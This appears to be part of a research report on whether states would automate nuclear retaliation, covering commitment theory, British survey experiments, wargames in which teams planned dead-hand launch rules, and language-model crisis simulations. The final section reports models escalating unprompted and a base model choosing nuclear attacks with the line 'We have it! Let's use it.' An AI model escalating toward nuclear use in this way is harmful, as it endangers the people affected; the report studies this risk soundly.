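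Human commitments can be easier to see than automated ones. Schelling describes a 1949 Norwegian directive that told officers to mobilise if the country was attacked, even without a government order, and to treat any later order to stop as false. In April 1940 Switzerland gave every soldier a similar instruction. It is hard to secretly withdraw an order that a whole army carries in its service books.

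Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, studied whether a contract with an agent can work as a commitment when rivals cannot see it. For example, a company's owner might pay a manager to compete aggressively in order to frighten rivals. Katz found that a hidden contract does not work as a commitment if everyone knows that some contract would solve the usual problems between owner and manager, and if the two have the same preferences about income and effort. Otherwise, it may still work. A machine's secret instructions resemble a hidden contract, since a government could tell its rivals one thing and program another.

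Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even a slight chance of error in what the second player sees can remove the advantage of committing first. Suppose the challenger has spies who are right 99 times in 100, but is already convinced that the defender has kept human control. If a spy reports a machine, the challenger dismisses the report as one of the rare mistakes. The defender then has no reason to install a machine, so the challenger's belief is correct. The challenger cannot be as certain that there is a machine, because the defender could then safely remove it and avoid the accidents it might cause.

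In *The Fragility of Commitment*, Morgan and Vardy (2013) reached a similar result for many standard games in which checking the first player's move slightly lowers the second player's payoff. If the second player is already sure what the first player did, it has no reason to check.

### Leaks, reputation and partial belief

*Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (van Damme and Hurkens, 1997) showed that Bagwell's conclusion holds only if each player settles on one action. If players sometimes choose at random, the challenger is unsure what the defender has done, so it pays attention to its spies. When the spies rarely make mistakes, the outcome can be close to what it would be if the challenger could see the machine directly. A laboratory test, *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, found no support for Bagwell's prediction among experienced players. But nobody has repeatedly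 faced an automated nuclear arsenal, so the experiment may not tell us much about how leaders would react to one.

In *Unobserved Delegation*, Fershtman and Kalai (1997) found that delegating in secret can still benefit a player, depending partly on whether the players meet repeatedly and how likely the secret is to be discovered. Schwartz and Horowitz respond to the bluffing problem with a similar argument. Spies or intercepted messages may reveal whether a machine is real, and a leader who publicly announces one risks his reputation, since rivals will be more suspicious next time if they catch him lying. Schwartz and Horowitz also think rivals would more readily believe the claim from a ruler who distrusts his own officers, or from one who is losing a war and desperate enough to gamble.

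These replies are partly convincing, but a bluff might last a long time, because if it works, nobody crosses the line or finds out what would have happened. Schwartz and Horowitz avoided this problem in their own survey by telling respondents in Britain that intelligence agencies had confirmed the system was switched on. Even then, members of Parliament did not find the automated threat significantly more credible than a human one.

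Schwartz and Horowitz also point out that rivals do not have to be fully convinced that a threat is automatic to be deterred by it. Suppose a challenger sees a 2 per cent chance that a human leader would retaliate, and will hold back only if the overall chance of retaliation is above 5 per cent. It will hold back if it sees a little over a 3 per cent chance that the defender has a machine that is certain to retaliate. But if it sees a 20 per cent chance of human retaliation and its threshold is 50 per cent, it has to put the chance of a machine above 37.5 per cent. Slight suspicion is therefore enough mainly when the threshold is low, and in those cases a modest human threat would often be enough too.

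If rivals even partly believe a state's claim to have such a machine, the state also benefits from making the claim, whether or not it is true. Building the machine is better than bluffing only if rivals then find the claim sufficiently more convincing, because of leaks for example, to outweigh the risk of accidents. A government that wants its threats to be more believable therefore has a stronger reason to talk about automation than to adopt it.

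The history of Perimeter suggests that the Soviet Union did not build it mainly to make its threats more believable. A machine can do that only if the enemy knows about it, and the Soviet government did not announce Perimeter. That fits better with Yarynich's view that it was a safeguard against hasty decisions. The later publicity in Russian state media may make Russia's threats more believable without giving the machine any more authority.

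## Survey experiments on automated nuclear threats

Very few researchers have tested whether people find an automatic threat more believable than a human one. The most direct evidence comes from three survey experiments in Britain, two on the public and one on Members of Parliament (MPs). Schwartz and Horowitz reported all three in *Out of the Loop* in May 2025 and published the journal version, *Delegating Destruction*, in January 2026.

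### An invasion of Estonia in 2030

Schwartz and Horowitz use the example of a Russian invasion of Estonia, set in 2030. In this scenario, the war in Ukraine formally ended in 2025 with Russia in control of much of Ukraine's east, and Vladimir Putin is still in power. Britain has promised to defend Estonia because both countries belong to NATO. Putin warns NATO to stay out, and the experiments varied how he does so.

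In the ambiguous version, Putin tells NATO not to fire missiles at Russian forces in Estonia or send strike aircraft against them, and adds that Russian radar and satellites could detect either, but he does not mention nuclear weapons. In the explicit human-controlled version, he threatens that Russia will immediately launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO does either, but says he will make the final decision. In the explicit automated version, which is preset launch on the scale of six degrees, he says AI systems will carry out the launch as soon as Russia's early-warning network detects the missiles or aircraft.

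Schwartz and Horowitz had Putin threaten to use "at least one" nuclear weapon because they thought few people would believe a threat of a massive attack, since such an attack would invite Russia's own destruction. Respondents who read either explicit threat were also told that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed Putin's order. In the automated version, the agencies had also confirmed that the system was on.

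The surveys measured credibility by asking respondents for the percentage chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed Putin's red line. They measured effectiveness by asking respondents to rate, on a seven-point scale, how strongly they supported or opposed British participation in crossing it. Respondents also estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon by mistake even if NATO did not cross the line.

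### Within-subject and between-subject comparisons

In the first public survey, all 800 respondents read the ambiguous threat and answered the questions. They then read a second version of the scenario, with about half randomly assigned to the human-controlled threat and the rest to the automated one.

A within-subject comparison compares a person's answers with their own earlier ones. If someone puts the chance of a Russian launch at 30 per cent after the ambiguous threat and 45 per cent after an explicit one, the explicit threat has added 15 points, however pessimistic that person was at the start. The first survey compared the automated threat with the human-controlled one by using different groups, a between-subject comparison, because no respondent read both. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, but differences between individuals still make the result less precise.

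The 117 MPs each read all three threats, with the two explicit ones in random order, so every comparison was within-subject, meaning between answers from the same people. Schwartz and Horowitz cite research in which this design cut standard errors, the usual measure of chance variation in an estimate, by 20 to 58 per cent. That is equivalent to having one and a half to nearly six times as many respondents, a large advantage in a survey of only 117. But an MP who reads two almost identical threats can easily guess that the researchers are interested in the machine, and may give the answer they seem to want. An MP may also repeat an earlier answer to look consistent. Schwartz and Horowitz cite studies that found both problems to be small.

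### What the British public answered

Just mentioning nuclear weapons had a large effect in the first public survey, in September 2023. After the ambiguous threat, 35 per cent of respondents thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, compared with 56 per cent after an explicit threat of either kind. Support for crossing the line was 54 per cent after the ambiguous threat and 45 per cent after an explicit one.

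Respondents who read the automated threat put the chance of a Russian launch about 12 points higher than those who read the human-controlled one. They were also more likely to strongly oppose crossing the line (20 per cent, compared with 10.9 per cent). Even so, between 42 and 47 per cent of respondents wanted Britain to cross it after an explicit threat.

The automated threat also raised the perceived chance of a mistaken launch by over 13 points. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that this fear could help the side making the threat by frightening the target into backing down. But the question was about mistakes that could happen even if NATO obeyed. A target has more reason to obey only if defying the threat becomes more dangerous relative to obeying it. Here both dangers rose by about the same amount, so automation did not make obeying look relatively safer. Respondents may simply have become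 more afraid of everything in the scenario.

The second public survey, of about 1,060 people in February 2024, omitted the statement that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed the statement because a real system might well have an override. Respondents still found the automated threat more credible and more likely to cause an accident. They were also somewhat less willing to cross the line, as expected, but the difference was not statistically significant. The estimate was too imprecise to show that the effect had disappeared, but it suggests that the first survey's result depended partly on that statement.

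| | First public survey | Second public survey | MPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | September 2023 | February 2024 | October 2024 |
| Respondents | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Wording | A computer makes the final decision | No mention of who makes the final decision | Same as the second public survey |
| Did automation make a launch seem more likely if NATO crossed the line? | Yes, by about 12 points | Yes | No, 39.1% against 38.5% |
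| Did it reduce support for crossing the line? | Yes | Not significantly | Yes, by about 9 points |
| Did it make an accident seem more likely? | Yes, by over 13 points | Yes | Not significantly, 28.2% against 26.3% |

### What the MPs answered

The results of the survey of MPs were almost the reverse of those from the second public survey. MPs thought Russia was about equally likely to carry out either explicit threat, but their support for crossing the line was about nine points lower when the threat was automated.

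The size of this effect is uncertain. The nine-point difference amounts to about ten people out of 117, and the average answer on the full seven-point scale moved by only 0.18 points. If automation had no effect, a nine-point difference would arise by chance about 1 per cent of the time according to the 2025 version and 2 per cent according to the journal. But the survey tested three outcomes, and with three independent tests, the chance that at least one passes the usual 5 per cent threshold by luck is about 14 per cent. Luck is a less likely explanation here because Schwartz and Horowitz registered their predictions in advance.

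It is also unclear how much automation adds to an explicit threat, which a leader can make without building an automated system. On the seven-point scale, moving from an ambiguous threat to an explicit human-controlled one made MPs more reluctant by 0.39 points, and automation added another 0.18. When the answers are reduced to support or no support, moving from an ambiguous threat to an automated one cut support by 13.3 percentage points, about nine of which came from automation. Whether automation or the explicit wording appears more important therefore depends on how the same answers are counted.

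### Why MPs might back down without believing the threat more

The MPs' answers do not fit the usual theory of commitment, in which automating a nuclear threat works by making retaliation seem more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz offer two other explanations.

One possible explanation is uncertainty. An MP might put the chance of a launch at 39 per cent under either threat, but think the true figure lies between 30 and 50 per cent for Putin and between 10 and 80 for the machine. The technology is new, and nobody can bargain with a computer as they might with Putin. Schwartz and Horowitz compare the MPs' caution to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God even if he probably does not exist, because the loss from being wrong could be infinite. The comparison does not fully explain the difference, because a nuclear war would be just as terrible if Putin started it himself, and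 MPs put the chance of that at 38.5 per cent. Uncertainty would explain the difference only if MPs disliked unknown odds more than known ones, or feared that a machine would keep firing after the first weapon. The survey asked about the chance of at least one launch, not how many would follow.

The other explanation is that MPs who want to stay out of the war have to defend that choice to voters, and an unprecedented machine may give them a better excuse than another threat from Putin. MPs could plausibly think about voters in this way. *Atomic Responsiveness*, a study of elite views on nuclear use, found that public support made elites notably more willing to endorse using nuclear weapons first against a country that has none.

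Further experiments could separate the two explanations. Researchers could ask MPs for a range as well as a best guess. If uncertainty is responsible, the ranges should be wider for the machine, and the MPs with the widest ranges should be the most likely to back down. Telling some MPs that intelligence agencies put the chance of a launch at exactly 40 per cent under either threat should also shrink the gap. To test the political explanation, researchers could tell some MPs that the decision would stay secret, or that most voters already wanted to stay out. If the gap then disappeared, MPs were probably using the machine as an excuse.

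The surveys of the public do not settle the question. In the first survey, automation made respondents less willing to defy the threat, even though they had no voters to answer to. They also found the automated threat more credible, which accounted for over a quarter of the effect. The rest could have come from uncertainty, a general fear of machines or something else.

### How far the answers apply to a real crisis

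In the experiment, intelligence agencies confirmed that the machine existed, which NATO would have trouble finding out in a real crisis. If respondents had thought there was only a 50% chance that the system was on, and the effect had shrunk in proportion, the 12-point rise in credibility in the first public survey would have been about 6 points. Schwartz and Horowitz deliberately chose strong versions of both threats and left the effect of doubt to later research.

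All three samples were British. Britain has its own nuclear weapons and a treaty commitment to Estonia, which could make its people harder to frighten than people in a country with neither. But Russia had used a partly automatic system before and had fought a long war in Ukraine with heavy losses, so respondents may have taken its threats more seriously than another country's. Schwartz and Horowitz think these considerations roughly balance. That may be true of this scenario, but the British results do not show how Indians would react to an automated nuclear threat from Pakistan, or South Koreans to one from North Korea.

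No replication or direct critique of the three experiments seems to have appeared by December 2026. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) covers nine countries, but it measures public support for military AI, not reactions to a threat. It therefore does not show whether people who oppose giving their own army such weapons would give in to an enemy that has them.

The scenario also concerns an aggressor that uses a nuclear threat to protect a conquest, so it does not test whether automation would deter a surprise attack on a state's own territory, which was Perimeter's purpose. Schwartz and Horowitz expect that automation might make threats more credible outside a crisis too, but they have not tested this.

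The respondents were not in danger, and answers about nuclear war can change with how a survey presents the choice. In experiments with nearly 3,000 Americans, *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) found that opponents of nuclear weapons became more willing to accept their use as the projected number of American military deaths rose. Scientific American, describing what appears to be the same research, reported that responses changed a lot with how the options were presented. Comparing two groups partly protects the British experiments from this problem. If the scenario made everyone unusually fearful, the fear would affect both groups and largely cancel out. But the comparison would still be biased if respondents were reacting to the words "artificial intelligence" and would feel differently about a real system after days of briefings.

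MPs are closer than the public to the people who would decide, though few are nuclear experts and most would have no part in the decision. Schwartz and Horowitz cite a review of 162 paired experiments in which elites and the public almost always reacted in the same direction. But the MPs in their own study differed from the public on both credibility and accidents, so prime ministers and presidents may not react as either group did.

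### Whether leaders would act on the results

The experiments measured how the targets of a threat respond, not whether a leader, Russian or otherwise, would choose to build the machine. If the results are right, a leader who wants to intimidate NATO has some incentive to automate, but may still prefer to keep control.

A shift in opinion also may not change what a government does. If 70 per cent of MPs supported crossing the line, a nine-point fall would still leave a majority of 61 per cent. Schwartz and Horowitz themselves described the incentives to automate as somewhat limited, given the null result on credibility among MPs.

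The first public survey did find one reason why automation might tempt a leader who has already decided to make an explicit nuclear threat. Schwartz and Horowitz had expected automating the threat to make the British public see Russia as more threatening and to increase support for military spending and for keeping Britain's nuclear weapons. Compared with a human-controlled threat, an automated one had no significant effect on any of these. They think this may be because concern about Russia was already so high that it had little room to rise. But both kinds of explicit threat did have these effects compared with the ambiguous one, so a leader who would otherwise have stayed vague would provoke a backlash in Britain by making an automated threat.

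In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, published in August 2026, Schwartz and Horowitz called the changes in attitude "meaningful but modest" and acknowledged that many respondents had not changed their minds. They wrote that the public was over 13 points more likely to expect a launch when the threat was automated. That is slightly more than in the first public survey. The figure may come from the second, since they described a sample of over 1,000 citizens. They repeated only one of their two explanations for the MPs' answers, the one about uncertainty.

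They also wrote that most leaders were unlikely to automate nuclear use, but that it might appear rational to a government that feared decapitation, expected AI to make it lose a conventional war quickly, or was already losing on the battlefield. None of these conditions fits the Russia in their scenario particularly well, since it has a large nuclear arsenal and has just invaded a much weaker neighbour. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, likewise expects states with a secure second strike to take fewer dangerous risks with AI, so the state best placed to make the threat in the survey may have relatively little reason to build an automated launch system. He also describes the evidence about how armed forces will use AI in their nuclear systems as "nascent" at best.

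Schwartz and Horowitz nevertheless think the danger is serious enough for NATO to prepare for it. They suggest that governments announce that they will impose penalties, such as sanctions, on any state they catch developing an automated launch system. They also want NATO to use wargames to work out how it would respond to an automated threat.

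## Wargames with human players

In a wargame, people play the decision-makers, often for several hours, and have to choose what their side will do. Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs wargames at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, told The Record that hers are more like "a National Security Council sitting around a table" than miniature tanks on a map. Each group has four to six people, who take roles such as head of state. A group that is short of time and arguing about bad options is closer to a real government than the respondents in the British surveys, who read about a crisis alone and answered a few questions. Wargames are therefore a better place to look for pressure to delegate.

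### What a game can measure

Armed forces have long used wargames to explore problems they cannot study directly. Proud Prophet, a 1983 American wargame, ended in a simulated nuclear exchange. According to *Play to prevent* (Rautenbach, 2025), it helped turn American policy away from the idea that nuclear escalation could be controlled.

In the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), people and an AI system separately played the American National Security Council in the same crisis over Taiwan. The human council escorted ships through China's blockade and told Beijing that it regarded an attack on an American satellite as an act of war. China backed down. The AI council was more cautious, and China invaded. Because each council played only once, the game cannot show what caused the different outcomes, and another group of people might have been more cautious than the AI.

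Rautenbach argues for experimental wargames in an article published by the European Leadership Network. Researchers simplify the rules so that they can run the same game dozens or hundreds of times and change one condition, such as whether the players have AI decision support. If they assign the conditions at random, a large difference in behaviour probably comes from the condition. Suppose 20 teams learn that their launch orders will get through, and 20 learn that an enemy can block them. If 2 teams in the first group and 10 in the second automate retaliation, luck alone would produce a gap that large only about 1 per cent of the time.

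That result would be good evidence that people who fear for their links become more willing to automate. It would not show how likely a real government is to do so, because the researchers put every team in a crisis that may never happen. If the crisis had a 1 per cent chance of occurring in the next decade, and half of governments would automate in it, the chance of a government automating in such a crisis over the decade would be 0.5 per cent. Players, like survey respondents, are also in no real danger.

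Wargame players do pay attention to the scenario. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) compared an online wargame with an identical survey, and 97.5 per cent of players correctly answered questions about the scenario, against 73 per cent of survey respondents. The two methods can produce different results. In *Evidence of the unthinkable*, a survey suggested that nuclear weapons tailored for particular effects made escalation more likely, but the trend weakened when people played a wargame. The effects that Schwartz and Horowitz found in Britain might therefore change if MPs had to debate the Estonia scenario in a wargame.

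### RAND's game with autonomous forces

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) draws on a wargame about conventional conflict between armed forces that used AI and autonomous systems. Players chose how much autonomy to give their systems and used different settings to signal resolve and commitment. This is close to Schelling's tactic of relinquishing the initiative.

The speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. An autonomous setting meant to signal resolve can also take away the time needed to correct a mistake. It may not work as a signal, since an enemy cannot easily see the setting.

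The game also suggested that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones. An attack on a crewed ship kills sailors, which makes it harder for their government to back down. The American garrison in West Berlin had the same effect. Yet players did not necessarily see replacing crewed forces with uncrewed ones as weakening a security commitment. Both can be true if an ally still feels protected while an enemy thinks it can destroy a drone without starting a war. RAND also expected machines to be worse than people at understanding deterrence signals, especially attempts to de-escalate.

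In this one game, players who had the option used autonomy to send a message, and fast machines escalated a conflict under the rules the designers had written. This shows that both are possible, but without a matching game with slower machines, nobody can tell how much of the escalation came from speed. RAND called the work exploratory and recommended more games, including some at the strategic level.

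### What players did when they knew less about a rival's AI

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes two games from early 2023 that had a comparison group. The 29 players all had at least ten years of national security experience. They led Green State, whose ally, Orange State, had a maritime dispute with Purple State. Green and Purple both had nuclear weapons and a second-strike capability.

CSIS randomly divided the players into two groups and gave them the same briefing except for the intelligence on Purple's AI. One group knew what AI capabilities Purple had and that they were equal to the players' own. The other group knew that Purple used AI but not how far Purple had integrated it into its decision-making. In both groups, Purple followed a script and escalated regardless of what the players did.

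In the first round, each player chose three responses from a menu of 24 diplomatic, informational, military and economic options. Purple then fired cruise missiles at an Orange airfield and naval base, killing four Green advisers. In the last round, Purple struck bases across both countries, along with Green's early-warning radars and intelligence satellites, and threatened to use nuclear weapons if Green hit back.

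Most comparisons found no statistically significant difference. Players in the two groups used a similar mix of instruments, chose responses of similar average severity and attacked similar parts of Purple's military network. They also rated the nuclear risk similarly on a six-point scale. But in the last round, players who did not know how Purple used its AI chose a significantly stronger conventional response. They argued that they had to "escalate to de-escalate", while those who knew more preferred limited strikes that left Purple a way out.

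Uncertainty about a rival's AI may therefore have made players more aggressive once a war had begun, though it did not make them expect nuclear war. The evidence for both findings is weak. With about 14 people in each group, a test would reliably detect only a very large difference, of at least about one standard deviation, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect on nuclear risk. CSIS also made at least six comparisons. If six comparisons are independent, the chance that at least one is significant by luck is about one in four. Members of each group also discussed the crisis in the same room, so one persuasive player may have influenced several answers.

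The players' discussions are more useful than the averages. Some players wanted to attack the part of Purple's network that supported its decisions, to slow the crisis and give people a chance to respond. Others worried that cutting Purple's communications would leave its software working from old information and giving worse advice. CSIS concluded that states will have to avoid blinding a rival in a way that sets off a "dead hand", a system that retaliates automatically. If so, a state that automates its retaliation might deter attacks on its command system, but it would depend on its enemy knowing which parts not to attack.

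CSIS also wrote that no senior national security leader is likely to hand all decisions to an algorithm in a crisis. This was the researchers' opinion, which the games did not test because players had no opportunity to hand over all decisions.

### When an enemy can block the launch order

Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran a much larger series, with 580 players in 115 teams. The players ranged from students to a former head of state, and about 71 per cent were American. Each team played the cabinet of a fictional country, Our State, which was in conflict with an equally strong nuclear-armed neighbour, Other State. In scenario 1, Other State stirred up an uprising in a disputed region and announced that it had taken over. In scenario 2, it invaded Our State and was considering a nuclear first strike.

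The researchers randomly varied whether a team had a cyber exploit and whether it learned that Other State had the same ability against it. The exploit was a way to break into Other State's NC3 that would probably stop Other State from launching nuclear weapons for a time. The descriptions of the two abilities were almost identical, including the warnings about what nobody knew.

| Could the team disable the enemy's NC3? | Could the enemy disable the team's? | Teams on nuclear alert in scenario 1 | Teams using nuclear weapons in scenario 2 |
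|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 41% | 21% |
| Yes | Yes | 38% | 11% |
| No | Yes | 28% | None |
| No | No | 28% | None |

No team with a vulnerable command system fired first unless it also had an exploit, though many strategists would have expected such teams to fire before they lost the ability to. In the teams that had only the vulnerability, 60 per cent of players in scenario 1 and 48 per cent in scenario 2 said that it had made them more restrained about nuclear weapons. Some doubted that their weapons would work.

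The teams that used nuclear weapons were those that could disable the enemy's. Schneider and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence. In scenario 2, 82 per cent of the teams that had an exploit but were not vulnerable themselves used it, as did 92 per cent of those that had an exploit and were vulnerable. A little over 30 per cent of the teams without an exploit still included one in their plans. Forty-three teams described campaigns to destroy or disable Other State's nuclear forces, and all but four of these relied on a cyberattack against its NC3.

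The percentages for nuclear use are weak evidence by themselves. Only 9 per cent of all teams used nuclear weapons in scenario 2, which is about ten teams at most, and the gap between 21 and 11 per cent is probably about three teams. The researchers also deliberately made the exploit unrealistically powerful, so that if it had no effect, they could rule out weaker ones too. In most cases, players remained reluctant to use nuclear weapons despite the pressure. One player reported being "overruled and impeached" as head of government for wanting to use them.

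The players in these games read nearly the same description of a cyber weapon twice, and trusted the weapon more when it belonged to them. Although no AI made any decision in the games, a leader may be similarly overconfident in an automated launch system and take the engineers' caveats more seriously when they concern a rival's system.

### Teams that planned a dead hand

Fear of losing the command system did have one dangerous effect. Schneider and colleagues report that many teams turned to pre-delegation, or even automation, to get around the vulnerability. Some teams also hoped this would make the enemy less confident in its cyber exploit.

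Schneider was more emphatic when she spoke to the journalist Ross Andersen. In *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*, Andersen reports her saying that players in many games wanted to fully automate their nuclear launch capability and let algorithms decide when to retaliate. He adds that the players seldom spelled out how this would work, or whether anyone could build such a system before the crisis ended.

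The published plans are hard to interpret because a nuclear site can act on its own either under a computer's control or because its officers have permission to fire. One team would "emphasize dead hand orders" to its nuclear forces. Another would protect its NC3 by disabling it and bringing it to "an autonomous level". A third would announce that every nuclear site, including submarines, could retaliate on its own authority if the country suffered a nuclear attack or lost the war. None of these plans clearly specifies that a computer would make the decision. One player wrote that the vulnerability encouraged both "autonomy of nuclear command" and a return to analogue equipment, and may have wanted missiles that did not depend on a network rather than missiles controlled by AI.

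Schneider and colleagues had the complete plans and concluded that some players were willing to take the human out of the loop. They give percentages for nuclear alert and nuclear use, but none for automation or pre-delegation. The games are good evidence that intelligent people under pressure will think of automated launch without prompting, but the reported figures don't show how many teams did.

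A fourth plan, from a team in scenario 1, was clearer and more worrying. The team gave lower-level commanders authority to launch a nuclear retaliation after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on its NC3, and planned to tell Other State about the rule. This is pre-delegation, but a machine could follow the same rule. In scenario 2, more than four in five of the teams that had an exploit attacked the enemy's NC3, many because they thought a cyberattack was less likely to cause escalation than an air strike. If the enemy had such a rule, a successful attack would have set off a nuclear war. The game could not show this because each team played without a live opponent.

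To follow such a rule, an automatic system would also have to determine who was responsible for the attack before it fired. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, an exercise about a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, participants favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or the AI itself. An enemy that had penetrated the command network might also be able to stop the system from firing, or make it fire by mistake.

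States can deal with the vulnerability in safer ways. Schneider and colleagues recommend networks with fewer central hubs and more routes between the people who control the weapons, so that an attacker cannot be confident of disabling everything at once. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* supports part of this advice. It argues that highly centralised command networks can create incentives for deliberate nuclear escalation, but also that complexity makes accidental escalation more likely, so designers cannot simply keep adding connections.

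### Games that offered players an AI weapon

In some later games, players decided how much authority to give a machine, though it controlled conventional weapons. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), 107 national security experts played through a fictional crisis between the United States and China. They could let an AI weapon fire automatically or restrict it to finding targets. The researchers varied the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training. The study mainly aimed to compare the experts with language models.

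In autumn 2025, Hoover ran a game with a similar choice. Keating, who took part, describes it in *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (2026). The players, mostly congressional-style staffers and specialists on China, played senior Chinese military leaders during a confrontation over Taiwan. A naval commander asked permission to switch on an AI hub that would coordinate the defences of every ship in the area and could fire at threats by itself. The hub had reached 95 per cent accuracy in tests but had never been used in combat.

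Every group kept the hub in a mode that required human approval before it fired, even as the crisis got worse. This is the most direct evidence so far about whether people will hand over a decision under pressure, and it counts against the forecast that they will. The hub could respond faster than any human, which is what Lowther and McGiffin wanted from AI, and the players knew that they might lose ships if they delayed.

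The evidence is limited because Keating does not give the number of groups, and Americans playing Chinese generals may be more or less cautious than real Chinese generals. In the script, the hub then malfunctioned and killed American personnel despite the human-approval setting. Players who had just seen it fail had a reason not to give it more freedom, so their first decision is more informative than their later ones. The accident also suggests that an instruction to keep a human in the loop works only if the system carries it out reliably.

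Participants in another exercise were also cautious about the risks of autonomy. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, worked with Hoover on a game in which the United States and China both sent large numbers of drones and uncrewed vessels into a crisis in the South China Sea. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* reports that the experts concluded the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules for uncrewed systems even if China refused to do the same. One argument was that a country reduces the overall chance of an accident by behaving predictably, even if its rival does not. This recommendation is the opposite of a race in which each side automates because it fears that the other has.

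*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a November 2025 wargame in which ChatGPT played Russia against fifteen NATO defence attachés and other senior military representatives in a dispute over a drilling platform near Svalbard. Some participants said that the speed of ChatGPT's replies put them under constant pressure, and its moves divided those who wanted to stay assertive from those who wanted restraint. ChatGPT never made a direct nuclear threat, partly because its instructions penalised escalation. The participants felt some of the time pressure that might tempt a government to automate, but they had no machine of their own to which they could delegate decisions.

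### The missing experiment

None of these games gave players an explicit choice to automate nuclear launch and reported how many took it. In RAND's game and Hoover's, players chose how much autonomy to give conventional forces, where a mistake could kill a ship's crew. Nuclear launch was at stake in the games about cyberattacks, but teams had to come up with the idea of automating it themselves. The forecast that pressure will lead states to delegate retaliation has therefore never been tested directly, even in a wargame.

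One reason may be that researchers do not expect governments to consider it. Rautenbach calls fully autonomous systems implausible and wants experimental games to focus on how AI advice changes human decisions. That priority makes sense if he is right, but the plans in Schneider's games are a reason to check whether he is.

In a direct test, each team could choose from options based on the six degrees of delegation, from software that filters warnings to a machine that works out its own response. Researchers could then vary the pressures thought to push states toward delegation.

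| Condition | Teams would learn either that | or that | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | They have a day to respond | They have five minutes | Whether haste makes people delegate |
| Leaders' safety | The leaders can survive an attack | An attack would probably kill them | Whether fear of decapitation does |
| Credibility | The enemy expects retaliation | The enemy doubts it | Whether players want a firmer threat |
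| Rival's choice | The rival relies on people | The rival has automated | Whether automation spreads |
| Alternatives | Trusted officers and spare command posts are available | Only the machine is available | Whether players prefer safer remedies |

Researchers could test all five conditions with the same teams by randomising each condition separately. Detecting a rise from 10 to 30 per cent in the share of teams that automate would take about 120 teams, 60 on each side of the comparison. Schneider and colleagues recruited almost that many. Detecting smaller effects, or conditions that matter only in combination, would take more.

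The game would also have to continue after teams chose whether to automate retaliation. Teams in the cyber games never found out what happened to a country with a dead hand, so they faced no consequences for choosing one. In a better test, two teams would play against each other, and sensors would occasionally report attacks that had not occurred. Researchers could then see whether players who had experienced a false alarm would choose automation again.

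Even then, players would be giving up authority they had held for only a few hours. A president or general secretary who has spent a career acquiring it may value it much more, so the experiment could overstate how readily real leaders would delegate.

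## How language models behave in simulated crises

A leader who is thinking of delegating a decision to a machine also has to ask what the machine would do. Researchers have begun to study this by having large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, run imaginary countries or advise their leaders. These models are cheap to run, and researchers can test them on the same crisis hundreds of times. The results are evidence about how dangerous delegation would be, not about whether leaders want it, though a government that reads them may become more or less willing to try.

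### The first simulations

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, simulated eight nations over 14 days. In each run, one language model controlled all eight, choosing every day from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to a full nuclear attack. One scenario began with an invasion, another with a cyberattack and a third with no conflict. The researchers tested each of five models ten times in each scenario and did not tell the models it was a simulation.

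All five models escalated at the start, even in the neutral scenario, and none of them de-escalated significantly over the two weeks. Nuclear attacks were rare for most of them, and GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never launched one. In the neutral scenario, nuclear attacks made up 0.21 per cent of GPT-3.5's actions, but the eight nations took hundreds of actions between them, so its simulations averaged 1.2 nuclear attacks each.

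The worst results came from GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm. About 7 per cent of its actions were nuclear, or roughly 20 per simulation. It once justified an attack by saying that many countries have nuclear weapons and "We have it! Let's use it." Ordinary GPT-4 took no nuclear actions, which suggests that the later training makes a large difference, but Rivera and colleagues warn that this training seems fairly easy to undo.

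*Human vs. Machine* compared language models with national security experts in a crisis game. Its first version covered the 107 experts mentioned earlier, and a later version covers 214, in 48 teams. The players advised the American president while a carrier group faced Chinese militia boats near Taiwan, and again after an AI weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties. They could choose from 21 actions, none of them nuclear.

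GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 did so for 10 actions and GPT-4o for 9, so the more capable models resembled the experts less. "About as often" here means only that the study found no statistically significant difference. The AI weapon's stated accuracy had no significant effect on what either the experts or the models recommended.

All three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI weapon pick targets. GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire on the Chinese boats when its briefing included the president's priorities, which ranked protecting American lives first and avoiding escalation last.

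The models imitated team discussion poorly. The simulated advisers made short statements and rarely disagreed, which *Human vs. Machine* calls "farcical harmony". In Schneider's wargames, by contrast, colleagues overruled a head of government who wanted to use nuclear weapons. Describing all the simulated advisers as strict pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to their choices.

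### Payne's 21 nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested newer models in a longer crisis between two fictional nuclear-armed states. One state, loosely based on the United States around 1960, had more nuclear weapons, and the other, loosely based on the Soviet Union of the same period, had a larger army. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

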